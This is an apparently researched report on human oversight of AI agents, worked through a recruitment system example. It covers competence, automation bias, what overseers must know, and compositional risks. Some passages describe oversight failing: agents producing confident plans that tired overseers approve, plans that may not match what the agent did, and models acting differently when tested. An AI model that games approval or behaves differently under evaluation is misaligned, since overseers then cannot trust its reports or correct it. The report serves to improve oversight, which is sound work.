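Even a perfectly divided team can fail for reasons unrelated to what its members know. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold:

- Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
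- Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk.
- Self-control: the person can choose a course of action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive.
- Fitting intentions: the person wants to reduce the risk, as the role requires.

Competence is deliberately absent from the list. Sterz and colleagues reason that competent people are more likely to gain and keep epistemic access, stay in control of themselves and use their power well. They doubt that an incompetent person could be effective at all. Competence is close to a precondition for effective oversight but does not guarantee it, because an overseer may know exactly which email to stop and have no way to stop it.

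Passi and Singh divide effective oversight differently, into knowledge, observation, control and intervention. They argue that intervention depends on the other three, so a pause button helps little if the person overseeing the system cannot tell when to press it. A confirmation prompt is easier to build than a readable account of what an agent has done, and in the agent systems they observed, developers tended to emphasise intervention, and sometimes control, over knowledge and observation.

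The two lists overlap enough to combine. The division of labour in the last two columns is an inference from both:

| Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | What competence supplies | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Control and intervention | Skill in choosing and using the available controls | The controls themselves, permission to use them, and enough time |
| Epistemic access | Knowledge and observation | Knowledge of the system and the ability to interpret signals | Signals that appear on the screen, in a readable form, before the harm |
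| Self-control | No direct equivalent | Awareness of one's own fatigue and habits | Manageable hours, breaks and varied work |
| Fitting intentions | No direct equivalent | An understanding of what the role is for | Freedom from targets or duties that reward approval |

Sterz and colleagues also list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, such as motivation, exhaustion and time pressure. Training is the only one they link to all four conditions. They base these links on reasoning and say that several need empirical research, so the links do not establish that training is the best use of an employer's money. Training also cannot add a control that the provider left out, though it can help someone use an existing control more skilfully.

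Competence requirements should give more attention to fitting intentions than they usually do. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a personnel manager who must invite only the best candidates and also correct unfair scores. If correcting unfairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. A knowledge test would not reveal this conflict. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and job design research, suggests that motivating and satisfying work makes good intentions more likely, but that designers may not be able to stop someone with bad ones. Employers can at least avoid paying reviewers by the number of cases they close.

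### How well people do the job

Experiments on automation bias suggest how far expertise protects an overseer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the clearest figures, from a study by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

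| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a great deal, but the most experienced group still got more than half of those cases wrong. The figures will not transfer directly to other work, since the researchers simulated the AI and made it wrong in almost a third of the later cases, but they undermine the assumption that hiring a domain expert is enough to deal with automation bias.

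*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues (2023) in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of errors, it does not show how often the clinicians were wrong, or whether they would have made more mistakes without the AI. It does suggest that employers who want fewer errors in AI-assisted work should look closely at how people use the AI's output.

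In both studies people judged one output at a time, but the overseer of an agent must also judge the steps that led to each output. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, most of them daily. The developers set limits in advance, planned tasks with the agent and reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched it work, and some noticed trouble only from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. They also used shortcuts when reviewing. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, and some took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.

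These were experienced programmers who knew that agents make mistakes, so ignorance does not explain the shortcuts. They described having to check a lot of code that they had not written, and to check it again after every correction. Many also gave the agent small tasks that they could easily check at the end, which Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest as a more favourable reason for the lack of monitoring. Twelve of the 17 participants worked for the same company as the researchers, and the interviews date from mid-2025, before the current generation of agents. The interviews show how capable people adapt to the work, but not how many errors they miss.

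In Passi and Singh's fieldwork, one error nearly went unnoticed. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then combine them, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent would have passed a check of its output. The researchers found the fault only when they reconstructed the steps. A recruitment overseer who checks only whether a score looks reasonable could miss the same kind of error.

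But reconstructing the steps takes time. Passi and Singh cite a test by Epperson and colleagues (2025) in which five agents exchanged 90 messages, containing 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of American presidents. At 240 words a minute, just reading the messages would take half an hour, six times as long as the recruitment overseer has for a whole review.

One of the laboratory's researchers had found a faster way to check the fly analysis. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so he plotted both and looked for two lines moving in opposite directions. If the lines did not, an earlier step had gone wrong. The check required expert knowledge of flies and a plot that showed the relevant movement. Even then, the plot might not reveal the one-frame shift. An employer setting competence requirements should ask experienced reviewers which quick checks they rely on,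 build those checks into the screen, and teach people what the checks can miss.

### Responsibility without control

These findings support an objection to having competence requirements at all. An employer could buy a system with a ten-minute reaction window, train an overseer and file the certificate. If unfair rejections later came to light, the certificate would show that a competent person was on duty, and the better the paperwork, the easier it would be to blame that person for the failure.

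Passi and Singh use Madeleine Clare Elish's term "moral crumple zones" for people placed where they absorb the blame for failures they had little power to prevent. Having many organisations involved makes this more likely, and the overseer is often the only person among them whose name appears beside the decision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that responsibility for agents is spread across many parties and that the AI Act's reliance on disclosure by providers does not adequately address this.

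Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, though they warn against treating this as a legal definition. By this test, it is unfair to blame an overseer who never saw the rejection or could not stop it, however well trained they were. People seem to recognise this themselves. In the experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those who had one. Feelings do not determine who deserves blame, but these findings suggest that a nominal role does not produce the sense of responsibility that employers may expect from it.

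The objection holds against a competence requirement on its own, but it is not a reason to drop such requirements, because an untrained overseer would be just as exposed to blame and less able to prevent harm. Article 26(2) of the AI Act lists authority and support alongside competence, and an employer should record all three together. A record showing that the emails went out before the overseer could open the case would help protect the overseer from blame. The employer should therefore show that a task is possible before certifying anyone for it.

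Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that with current agents "oversight degrades the overseer". Agents produce more material than a person can follow and keep interrupting for approval. People stop paying close attention to what they approve, and they may also lose the skill to judge the work as they do less of it themselves.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. A provider might treat approvals as evidence that its agent works well and use them to improve the next version. If tired overseers approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, the next version will produce more of them. Overseers then examine the plans less carefully, and their approvals become even less informative. In the recruitment system, reviewers might rarely override scores because the model is accurate or because they have given up. A provider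 that assumes the model is accurate may be treating scores that tired reviewers left unchanged as evidence that it works well.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines is a poor guide to whether they will adapt to agents. A search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise, often while a longer plan is still running. They also argue that better explanations will not solve the problem, because explanations help but can also increase misplaced trust, and no interface prevents fatigue during a long shift.

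The paper by Mitchell and colleagues is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from chatbots, medicine and older forms of automation. That research gives good support to the claim that attention fades during repetitive approval, which also fits what the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues. The feedback loop is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues call it potential and do not measure it in a working system. The claim about attention matters to an employer even without the feedback loop. If fatigue is part of the job, a person who finds every fault in a morning test has not shown that they can still do so late in the afternoon.

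### Training the person or changing the system

Most available remedies change the system or the work around it. The easiest is often to remove the need for judgement. Mitchell and colleagues recommend automated checks for properties that can be checked without judgement. For example, a few lines of code could stop the agent from rejecting anyone whose record contains an "N/A", which would give the overseer one less thing to remember. Such a rule catches only faults that somebody has already thought of, so the employer still needs an overseer for the rest.

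Another remedy is to hold actions. If the agent kept all rejections until the next morning, the reviewers could release them as a batch and would be more likely to notice that many of the lowest scores belonged to people with a missing date. Mitchell and colleagues favour this kind of batch review because people can evaluate related actions together. Applicants would wait a day longer for bad news, which seems a minor drawback. A hold gives reviewers more time to act but does not reduce their work, so an employer with too few reviewers would only have a larger backlog.

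Sterz and colleagues suggest letting overseers slow a system's output, which reduces the work. One overseer can review 72 cases in six hours, so if one application in five goes to review, the system could process 360 applications a day instead of 600. The employer could still process 600 by reviewing only 12% of them, but more people would go without a review and patterns would take longer to appear.

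The reviewers could also check decisions afterwards. This suits actions that the employer can undo. For example, a recruiter can usually reinstate a rejected applicant while the vacancy is open. It is less suitable if the applicant may have accepted another job by then, and useless if an agent has permanently deleted the only copy of a file. Review afterwards can also counter automation bias if the reviewer first judges the application without seeing the score. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for themselves partly reduces the influence of the system's answer, although people like such systems less.

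The remaining option is not to deploy the system, or to deploy it without the power to act. According to Sterz and colleagues' summary, the researcher Ben Green has argued that institutions should have evidence that people can oversee a system before relying on that oversight. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the institution. An employer that cannot show its overseers can stop a bad rejection could still let the system draft the emails and have recruiters send them, provided the recruiters have time to read them first.

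To choose between training and redesign, an employer should first calculate whether an overseer who never makes a mistake would have enough hours for the work and could react in time. If not, the employer has to change the system or the staffing. The employer should then check whether the overseer can see the necessary signals and has permission to act on them. If not, the employer has to change the screen or the permissions.

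If the task passes both checks, the employer should give it to the best-prepared person available, perhaps an experienced recruiter who helped set up the system. This person should work a full shift with the same screen, permissions and queue as the assigned overseer. If the expert succeeds where the overseer fails, the employer should train the overseer or choose someone else. If the expert also fails, more training is unlikely to help and the employer should change the system.

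In the recruitment system, one overseer cannot check all the emails within the ten-minute delay, so the employer should add a reviewer and hold the emails for longer before paying for any training course. If the employer cannot find a change that lets even the expert succeed, it should not let the agent send rejections.

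## What the overseer must know about architecture, capabilities and limits

Once an employer has made the oversight task possible, it can work out what the overseer needs to know about the system. "Understands the architecture" is a poor way to put the requirement, because two examiners could easily disagree about whether someone meets it. An examiner can instead ask the person to do five things:

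- draw the route that data takes through the system;
- name what each component receives and what it passes on;
- point out which components can act on the outside world, and with what permissions;
- locate everything the system stores;
- predict what the other components will do if one of them stops.

This list is inferred from Article 14(4) of the AI Act and from the ways composed systems go wrong. No law or standard contains it.

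### The five tasks in the recruitment system

A full answer for the recruitment system might look like this. The entries on storage and stopping are assumptions, because they depend on how the provider built the software.

| Component | Receives | Passes on | Can change outside the system | Stores | If it alone stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parser | The CV | Labelled fields | Nothing | The parsed record | New applications wait; parsed ones continue |
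| Retrieval component | The vacancy and the employer's files | Criteria | Nothing | A search index of the files | The scoring model may run without criteria |
| Scoring model | Fields and criteria | A number from 0 to 100 | Nothing | Nothing between applications | No new scores; the agent uses those it has |
| Agent | Scores and contact details | A ranked list and rejection emails | Applicants' inboxes, the recruiter's list | Notes and earlier scores | Depends on where the emails wait |
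| Orchestrator | Every component's output | The next call, or a case for review | Nothing directly | The stage each application has reached | No new calls; waiting emails may still leave |

The scoring model does not receive the original CV, so a correct data-flow diagram has no line from the CV to the model. An overseer who draws that line will mistake a low score for a judgement on what the applicant wrote.

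The overseer has to understand inputs and outputs down to the individual values. An "N/A" in the end-date field could mean that the applicant left the date out, that she still has the job, or that the parser failed to read the date. The scoring model receives the same three characters in each case, so the overseer has to open the CV to find out which it is.

The same knowledge lets an overseer trace a result to the component that produced it. Sometimes the cause is outside the AI. In one of AESIA's examples, a device with a physical fault mismeasures a patient's blood, so the insulin system proposes an unsuitable dose. A doctor who blames the model leaves the faulty device in use.

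An agent's permissions are easy to underestimate. According to Nannini and colleagues, recruitment agents may rank CVs, draft emails, schedule interviews and screen candidates by chat. These agents connect to the applicant database, calendar, email system and internal personnel database. For each connection, the overseer should know whether the agent can read, write, send or delete. Nannini and colleagues mention a draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, which gives the example of an email agent that needs to read messages but not send or delete them.

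Overseers should understand the difference between instructing a language model to respect a limit and enforcing that limit outside the model. A model told not to send emails may still try to send them, but it cannot if its account has no sending rights.

What the system stores in memory determines which later decisions a correction affects. Suppose the applicant has applied for two vacancies. The overseer fills in her missing date for one of them, and the scoring model returns a better score. If the agent kept her earlier score in its notes, it may still rank her near the bottom for the other vacancy. The system also usually doesn't learn from a correction, although overseers may assume it does. A language model carries nothing from one application to the next unless another component stores the text and feeds it back.

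Predicting the effects of a stop is probably the hardest of the five tasks, because it can depend on a detail that few diagrams show. The agent's rejection emails go out ten minutes after ranking. If they wait inside the agent, halting it keeps them from going out. But the agent may instead hand each email to the mail server immediately, with an instruction to deliver it in ten minutes. Halting the agent then doesn't stop the emails it has already handed over, and the overseer has to stop the mail server's queue. The employer can find out which design it has in fifteen minutes by scheduling a rejection to a test address, pressing the stop button and seeing whether the email arrives.

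### How much each role needs to know

Overseers can do this work without knowing how engineers train a language model, but they should know some of the limits that result from training. For example, a model may have no information about a professional qualification introduced after its training data ends, so the overseer needs to know roughly when that data ends.

The reviewer who handles single cases must be competent in all five tasks and able to name the component that produced any result on the screen. A technician who watches aggregate figures also has to know how changing a prompt template or setting shifts the scores, and the developer has to know the code.

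The head of recruitment needs to know much less, but should be able to list every action the system takes without a person's approval, because that manager decides whether to allow them. An auditor has to check the overseer's drawing against the running system, and should do this from the configuration records because the overseer's account could repeat the overseer's mistakes.

### Whether knowing the system helps people catch its errors

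Psychologists call a person's working idea of how something behaves a *mental model*. The case for teaching architecture rests on the assumption that people who have an accurate mental model of a system catch more of its errors. The research supports a narrower claim than that.

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied one part of the mental model, knowing when an AI system errs. Participants repeatedly decided whether to accept the system's advice and could learn from the results. They did better when the errors consistently followed a simple rule, because they could then work out when to override the advice. The finding supports teaching overseers specific failure conditions, such as "the score is unreliable when an end date is blank". It is less encouraging for overseeing agents, whose errors seldom follow such a simple rule.

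*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explaining an AI system's recommendations made people more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct, and did not make people's final decisions more accurate.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) cites mixed evidence on whether AI assistance improves performance. Expert radiologists may gain nothing from AI predictions, a more capable AI can make a team worse, and a meta-analysis found that human-AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone. Other studies it cites found large gains.

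One reason, which bears directly on architecture, comes from the paper's mathematical model. The model represents evidence as a set of cues and measures what share of the AI's cues the human already has. When that share is large, agreement between the two adds little evidence, but people who neglect the overlap treat the agreement as an independent second opinion.

A recruitment overseer might read the fields parsed from a CV and then the score. If the parser has dropped a date, both the overseer and the scoring model lack it and may reach the same wrong answer. Opening the CV gives the overseer information that the model never had. Only someone who knows the data flow would know that the CV and the parsed fields differ.

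The model's numerical results are a weaker guide to practice. With GPT-4o, the AI alone outperformed the team. A simulated rule for calibrating trust recovered about 2.6 percentage points of the team's accuracy with that model, and almost nothing with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B. Both models are old, and the rule was simulated rather than applied by trained people, so these results don't justify planning for a gain of that size.

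*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) traced who introduced and who caught each error in three experiments, in which a human worked with a lead agent and several other agents called "cogs". The human caught 12% of the cogs' errors in each of the first two experiments and 26% in the third. Agents often diagnosed faults from code and logs, while the human checked whether the results made physical sense. The human's own errors were mostly slips, misread statuses and inaccurate estimates.

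The agents caught many errors themselves, so 12% is not the share a person working alone would find. The researchers also did not compare people who knew the system well with people who did not, so the rise to 26% may have causes other than better knowledge. Still, the figures are low enough to make an employer cautious about treating one overseer as the main defence against agents' mistakes. They also suggest that knowledge of the architecture cannot replace knowledge of the subject, in this case physics.

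Given this evidence, an employer should ask overseers to predict how the system will behave rather than to explain it. An examiner could show an overseer a CV with no end date and ask what will happen to the score, and why, before revealing the score. Someone who can recite how the parser works may still predict the wrong result.

### Reading evidence of capability

Overseers also need to know how well the system works. Most of the information they get about this will be percentages from a provider. They rarely have to calculate these figures, but they should know what the figures leave out.

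Suppose the provider reports that the parser is right for 98% of CVs, the retrieval component for 99% and the scoring model for 95%. If errors occurred independently and any single error spoiled the result, the system would handle 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95, or about 92%, of applications correctly. The true figure could be higher, because some parsing errors don't affect the score. It could also be lower, because some failures, such as the case of the applicant with no end date, appear in none of the three error counts. Only an end-to-end test, from CV to decision, would catch such failures.

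Better components do not always make a better system. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, found an example in two models that OpenAI released in November 2026. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the firm's general index, but the same on its index for coding agents, where the model works inside a program that gives it tools. The cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points on the general index but lost 3 as a coding agent, mainly because it left key facts out of its answers more often in one of the tests. An employer that replaced the old model because of the general index might have seen no benefit.

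Test conditions may differ from those of the job. A parser that reads typed, single-column CVs almost perfectly may do badly on a photographed page, and a provider can truthfully report the high accuracy figure to an employer whose applicants mostly send photos taken on their phones. The overseer should compare the languages, file types, tools, instructions and settings in the test with those in the live system. The instructions are probably the easiest to forget.

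Average accuracy can hide a group for whom the system fails completely. Suppose the whole recruitment system decides correctly on 95% of its 600 daily applications, which leaves 30 errors. If 30 applicants a day give no end date, the system could be wrong about every one of them and right about everyone else, and its average accuracy would still be 95%.

Separate results for each group help only if the test included enough people from each group. If the testers tried ten applicants with no end date and the system handled all ten correctly, the true error rate for such applicants could still be as high as 26% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

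Confidence is another poor substitute for accuracy. The recruitment system's score of 31 measures how well an applicant fits the vacancy, but doesn't show how likely that rating is to be right. Some components display a confidence figure, which the employer can compare with outcomes. If a component marks 200 cases as 90% certain, about 180 should turn out to be correct. If only 150 do, the overseer should treat a displayed "90%" from that component as closer to 75%.

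Fluent wording is poor evidence that an answer is correct. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) observes that language models often give confident, incorrect answers when they are uncertain. It cites earlier research that attributes this to the tests used to evaluate models, most of which reward guessing because a guess sometimes earns a point, unlike a blank answer.

### How one component changes the limits of the whole

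Jackson and colleagues, who work at Artificial Analysis, designed their test to penalise guessing. One of its measures is the hallucination rate, which shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

In autumn 2026 the leading models differed widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6.2 Astra 59% at maximum effort, where effort is roughly how much computation a model uses before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Carbon at 4% on medium effort, little more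 than a third of its rate on high effort.

All these figures come from version 1.1 of the test. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists its settings as 3,000 private questions, open answers, a single run and no tools. Jackson and colleagues describe the original version, in which the questions covered 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business, and each had a short, exact answer. The instructions told the model that it should answer only if it was confident and that not answering was better than being wrong.

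The 59% rate measures wrong answers as a share of the questions that a model did not get right, not as a share of all its answers. Argon answered 48% of the questions correctly, so its 4% rate applies to the other 52% and amounts to about two wrong answers per hundred questions. A model that answered 70% correctly and had a rate of 59% would give about 18 wrong answers per hundred.

A low hallucination rate does not make a model more capable overall. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Argon 50 points and GPT-6 Astra 57 on its general index, although GPT-6 Astra had a 50% hallucination rate.

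The same term can also cover very different measurements. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which OpenAI changed to 2% within about three hours. Artificial Analysis's figure for the same model is 25 times the revised one, so the two almost certainly measure different things. An overseer learns very little from a 2% hallucination rate in a brochure without knowing what it is a percentage of.

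To see what the rate can do to a composed system, suppose the employer adds a component that decides from memory whether a foreign qualification meets the vacancy's requirements. It handles 100 qualifications a day. Suppose also that either of two models would answer 60 correctly, that neither gives partly correct answers, and that the rates from the test carry over:

| Outcome per 100 qualifications | Model with a 59% rate | Model with a 4% rate |
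|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 2 |
| No answer | 16 | 38 |

Both models have an accuracy of 60%, but they create different work for the overseer. The model that guesses often gives 84 answers that look alike, 24 of them wrong. If each check takes five minutes, checking them all takes seven hours, and the overseer has only six usable hours in a day. The cautious model leaves 38 visible gaps, which take a little over three hours to fill, and two wrong answers that will probably get through. Changing this one component therefore changes how many overseers the employer needs and which skill they use most.

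The other components can also cancel the benefit. If the orchestrator treats a missing answer as "requirement not met", it turns 38 open questions into 38 failures before anyone sees them. If the employer's instructions require a yes or a no, the model cannot decline, and its low rate from the test no longer means much. An overseer should therefore know whether each model can return "don't know" and what the next component does with that answer.

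The assumption that the rates carry over is generous. A real system would probably let the model search a database of qualifications, which might greatly reduce wrong answers. The rate could still matter in such a system. Jackson and colleagues suggest that less knowledgeable models that seldom guess may suit systems with tools, because they can send a question to a tool when they detect a gap in their knowledge.

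### Why nobody can test every path

The recruitment orchestrator calls its components in a fixed order, so testers have only one path to test. An agent that chooses its own tools can take many more. If it chooses among k tools at each of n steps, there are up to kⁿ possible paths. Ten tools and six steps give up to a million. Testing each path once, at one minute per test, would take nearly two years of continuous running, and each path can also behave differently with different inputs.

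The formula gives an upper limit on the number of paths. Some tools cannot usefully follow others, and most agents probably use a few sequences far more than the rest. Designers can also reduce the number by removing tools that an agent doesn't need, which makes the agent easier to test and less dangerous. Three tools and four steps allow only 81 paths.

Even a fixed order leaves many combinations of inputs. The parser fills in five fields, each of which may be correct, missing or wrong, so there are 3⁵, or 243, combinations, not counting differences in language and page layout.

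Testers therefore work with samples. If they run 300 randomly chosen applications and find no failures, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. This limit comes from the rule of three, which is roughly three divided by the number of trials. At 600 applications a day, a rate just under 1% would still mean almost six failures a day. The result also applies only to applications like those in the sample, handled by the same configuration. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, which limits what testers can infer from any result.

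An overseer can learn which conditions the system was tested in, but can't know how it will behave outside them. Suppose the employer tested the recruitment system on typed CVs in English and German, with every component running. A CV in Portuguese then scores 74. The score looks normal, and an overseer who checks only low scores would let it through. But the employer hasn't tested whether the system scores Portuguese CVs accurately, so it has no more reason to trust a high score than a low one. The overseer should hold the case, have someone who reads Portuguese judge the CV, and report the gap in testing.

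Holding every unusual CV would soon fill the queue, and the system may still work correctly in conditions it wasn't tested in. The employer should decide in advance which untested conditions call for a hold and which only for a note in the record, so that an overseer with four minutes per case doesn't have to. A missing component probably calls for a hold, and an unfamiliar font only for a note.

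### Questions that test the knowledge

An employer can test this knowledge with questions that an examiner can mark. The answers below fit the recruitment system as described. The employer will depend on the provider for many of the documents.

| Knowledge item | Question that tests it | Acceptable answer | Document that supplies the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flow | Does the scoring model receive the CV? | No, only the parser's fields and the criteria | Data-flow diagram |
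| Inputs and outputs | What can "N/A" in the end-date field mean? | No date given, a current job, or a date the parser missed; open the CV to find out | Specification of the parser's fields |
| Permissions | What can the agent do without anyone's approval? | Rank applicants and email rejections to those whom nobody reviews | Permission list for the current configuration |
| Stored memory | You correct a date. Where might the old score survive? | In the agent's notes, which it may use for another vacancy | List of what each component stores |
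| Effects of a stop | The scoring model stops. What happens to rejections already waiting? | They still leave unless someone holds outgoing emails | Record of the latest stop test |
| Source of a result | Which component gave this applicant a low score, and why? | The scoring model, because the parser passed on a blank date | Log of the case |
| Component and system accuracy | The parser is 98% accurate. How often is the final decision right? | The figure can't show that; an end-to-end result is necessary | End-to-end test report |
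| Accuracy for groups | Average accuracy is 95%. Is that true for people with no end date? | Not necessarily; check their separate result and how many the testers included | Test results by group |
| Confidence | A component marks a result as 90% certain. How far can you rely on it? | Only as far as past results marked 90% have proved correct | Comparison of stated confidence with outcomes |
| Guessing | A model has a hallucination rate of 4%. What is that a percentage of? | The questions it did not answer correctly, under the settings of that test | Model test report, with settings |
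| Untested conditions | A Portuguese CV scores 74. What do you do? | Hold it, get a judgement from someone who reads Portuguese, and report the gap | List of tested conditions and the policy on holds |

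## Which risks of combination the overseer must recognise

An overseer who knows how data moves through the recruitment system also has to know what can go wrong between its parts. Component tests help little with this, because a developer usually tests each part against its own specification. For the applicant who gave no end date, both parts pass their tests because neither specification covers how the scoring model should handle a blank from the parser.

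The problem also occurs outside AI. *Risks Relating to System Compositions*, a Communications of the ACM column on software in general, gives several reasons why well-designed components can combine badly. Specifications are always incomplete. Components from different developers may rely on incompatible assumptions about the data they exchange, and security or privacy policies that work separately may contradict each other when combined. If a property of the parts does not carry over to the whole, the results of analysing the parts probably don't either.

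It makes sense for an overseer to sort compositional risks by mechanism, since the mechanism largely determines what to do first. Seven categories cover most of these risks. They overlap, and a single bad rejection can belong to three of them.

### Errors passed along a chain

A component normally treats its input as correct. If the parser misreads 2019 as 2009 in a start date, the scoring model credits the applicant with ten extra years of experience, and the agent ranks her using a score that looks like any other.

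Suppose the agent ranks and emails correctly 97% of the time. Adding it to the earlier figures for the parser, the retrieval component and the scoring model, and again assuming that errors are independent and that any single error spoils the result, gives this share of correct results:

0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 89.4%

Of 600 applications a day, about 64 go wrong. The orchestrator sends one application in five to the overseer, so about 13 of the 64 reach the overseer before the agent acts, and the other 51 do not.

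The assumption of independence matters less here than it might seem. If the errors fell on the same applications as often as possible, the total would be 30 wrong cases a day, the same as from the weakest stage alone. If no two errors fell on the same application, the total would be 66.

The last stage can also hide how weak the first one was. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a sequence of components estimating a probability, in which the later stages produced a confident figure without checking that the earlier stages had supplied substantial evidence. Few failures of this kind trigger an alarm. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, 75.17% of failures were silent, meaning that the system raised no error and returned a plausible but unusable answer, which people could recognise only by inspecting it.

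The overseer can see a difference between the original and something later in the chain, such as a date on the CV that does not match the parsed field. The overseer should first hold the case and work back to the earliest point where the two differ, then correct the error there and rerun everything after it. Overriding the score alone would leave the wrong date in the parsed record, where it could affect the applicant's next application.

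An error in the log does not prove that the result is wrong. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied debates in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Of 500 debates that ended correctly, 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates. The big difference was in recovery, with a wrong framing of the question persisting in 60% of the failed debates but only 8% of the successful ones. An overseer who finds an early mistake should therefore check whether a later step corrected it before discarding the result.

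### Mismatched assumptions between components

Sometimes every component follows its own rules correctly, but the rules conflict. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave a simple demonstration of this in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, using two driving models. They trained one on a US convention, under which drivers move right to let an emergency vehicle pass, and the other on an Indian convention, under which they move left. The models failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations before this training and in 31 of 40 after it.

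The models were versions of GPT-3.5, now very old, and the researchers trained them to disagree, so nobody should expect a similar failure rate in an office. But the mechanism doesn't depend on weak models. Each driver did exactly what it was trained to do, and testing either one alone would have found nothing wrong.

In recruitment, the parser might write 04/05/2021 for the fourth of May while the scoring model reads it as the fifth of April. The difference is only a month, and most applicants' scores would hardly change. But a job listed as running from 04/05/2021 to 05/04/2021 lasts about a month in one reading and ends before it starts in the other. A careful reviewer may notice a negative length of employment, but not the hundreds of small distortions in other records.

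Agents that exchange messages in ordinary language have a similar problem, because they can state or assume something without confirming it. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) sorts such failures into clusters, using puzzles that agents had to solve together. The clusters include giving incorrect counts without confirmation, assuming that mappings were correct, and making moves in a cube puzzle without confirming the layout.

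An overseer should suspect a mismatch between components when values look valid but lead to absurd results, particularly if the affected applicants have something in common, such as a country or a CV template. The overseer should put the whole group on hold before correcting any single case, and report both the value one component passed on and how the next component interpreted it. An overseer who reports only that "the parser is broken" will send a developer to look for a fault that isn't there.

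### Shared weaknesses

An employer worried about the 64 wrong cases might add two automated checkers, each of which misses 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both will miss a given error 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so about 0.6 of the 64 cases would go undetected each day.

Their misses are unlikely to be independent. If *p* is the share of errors that each checker misses and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is:

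p² + ρp(1 − p)

The first term is the joint miss rate if failures are independent. The second accounts for the tendency to fail together and is zero when the correlation is zero. With a correlation of 0.3, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.7%, and the employer misses about 2.4 wrong decisions each day. Over 250 working days, it would miss nearly 590 instead of about 160.

A second checker is still worth having, since one checker alone would miss 6.4 cases a day, but it helps less than the simple multiplication suggests. With a correlation of 1, it would add nothing.

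The figure of 0.3 is an assumption, but researchers have good evidence that language models' errors are correlated. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten possible answers each. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had picked among the nine wrong answers at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. Its actual share ranged fairly evenly from 23% to 100%, which implies an average of about 61%.

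*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered 349 models on one set of results, 71 on another and 20 on a set of résumés. Two models often gave the same answer even when both were wrong, and more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

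These agreement rates measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer once both are wrong, whereas the ρ in the formula measures how often they are wrong on the same cases. Some questions are also harder than others, which would produce correlated errors even between models with nothing in common. Those errors still matter to the employer, because the checkers are there to catch the hard cases.

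Newer research suggests that the problem persists. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a work on panels of AI judges titled *Nine judges, two effective votes*. Under the standard formula for equally correlated judgements, n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), nine judges are equivalent to two independent ones when the correlation is about 0.44. If the correlation in the recruitment system were that high, both checkers would miss 3.2 cases a day.

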